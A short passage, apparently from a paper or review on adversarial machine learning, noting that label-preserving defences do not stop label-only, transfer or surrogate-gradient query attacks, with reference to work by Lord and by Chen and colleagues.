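Defences that leave the predicted label unchanged don't weaken label-only attacks, though these usually need many more queries than score-based attacks. Transfer attacks are also unaffected. An attacker can also combine a surrogate's gradients with a few queries, as Lord and colleagues do. Chen and colleagues don't test such combinations because they consider it unrealistic for an attacker to have the training data needed for a good surrogate.
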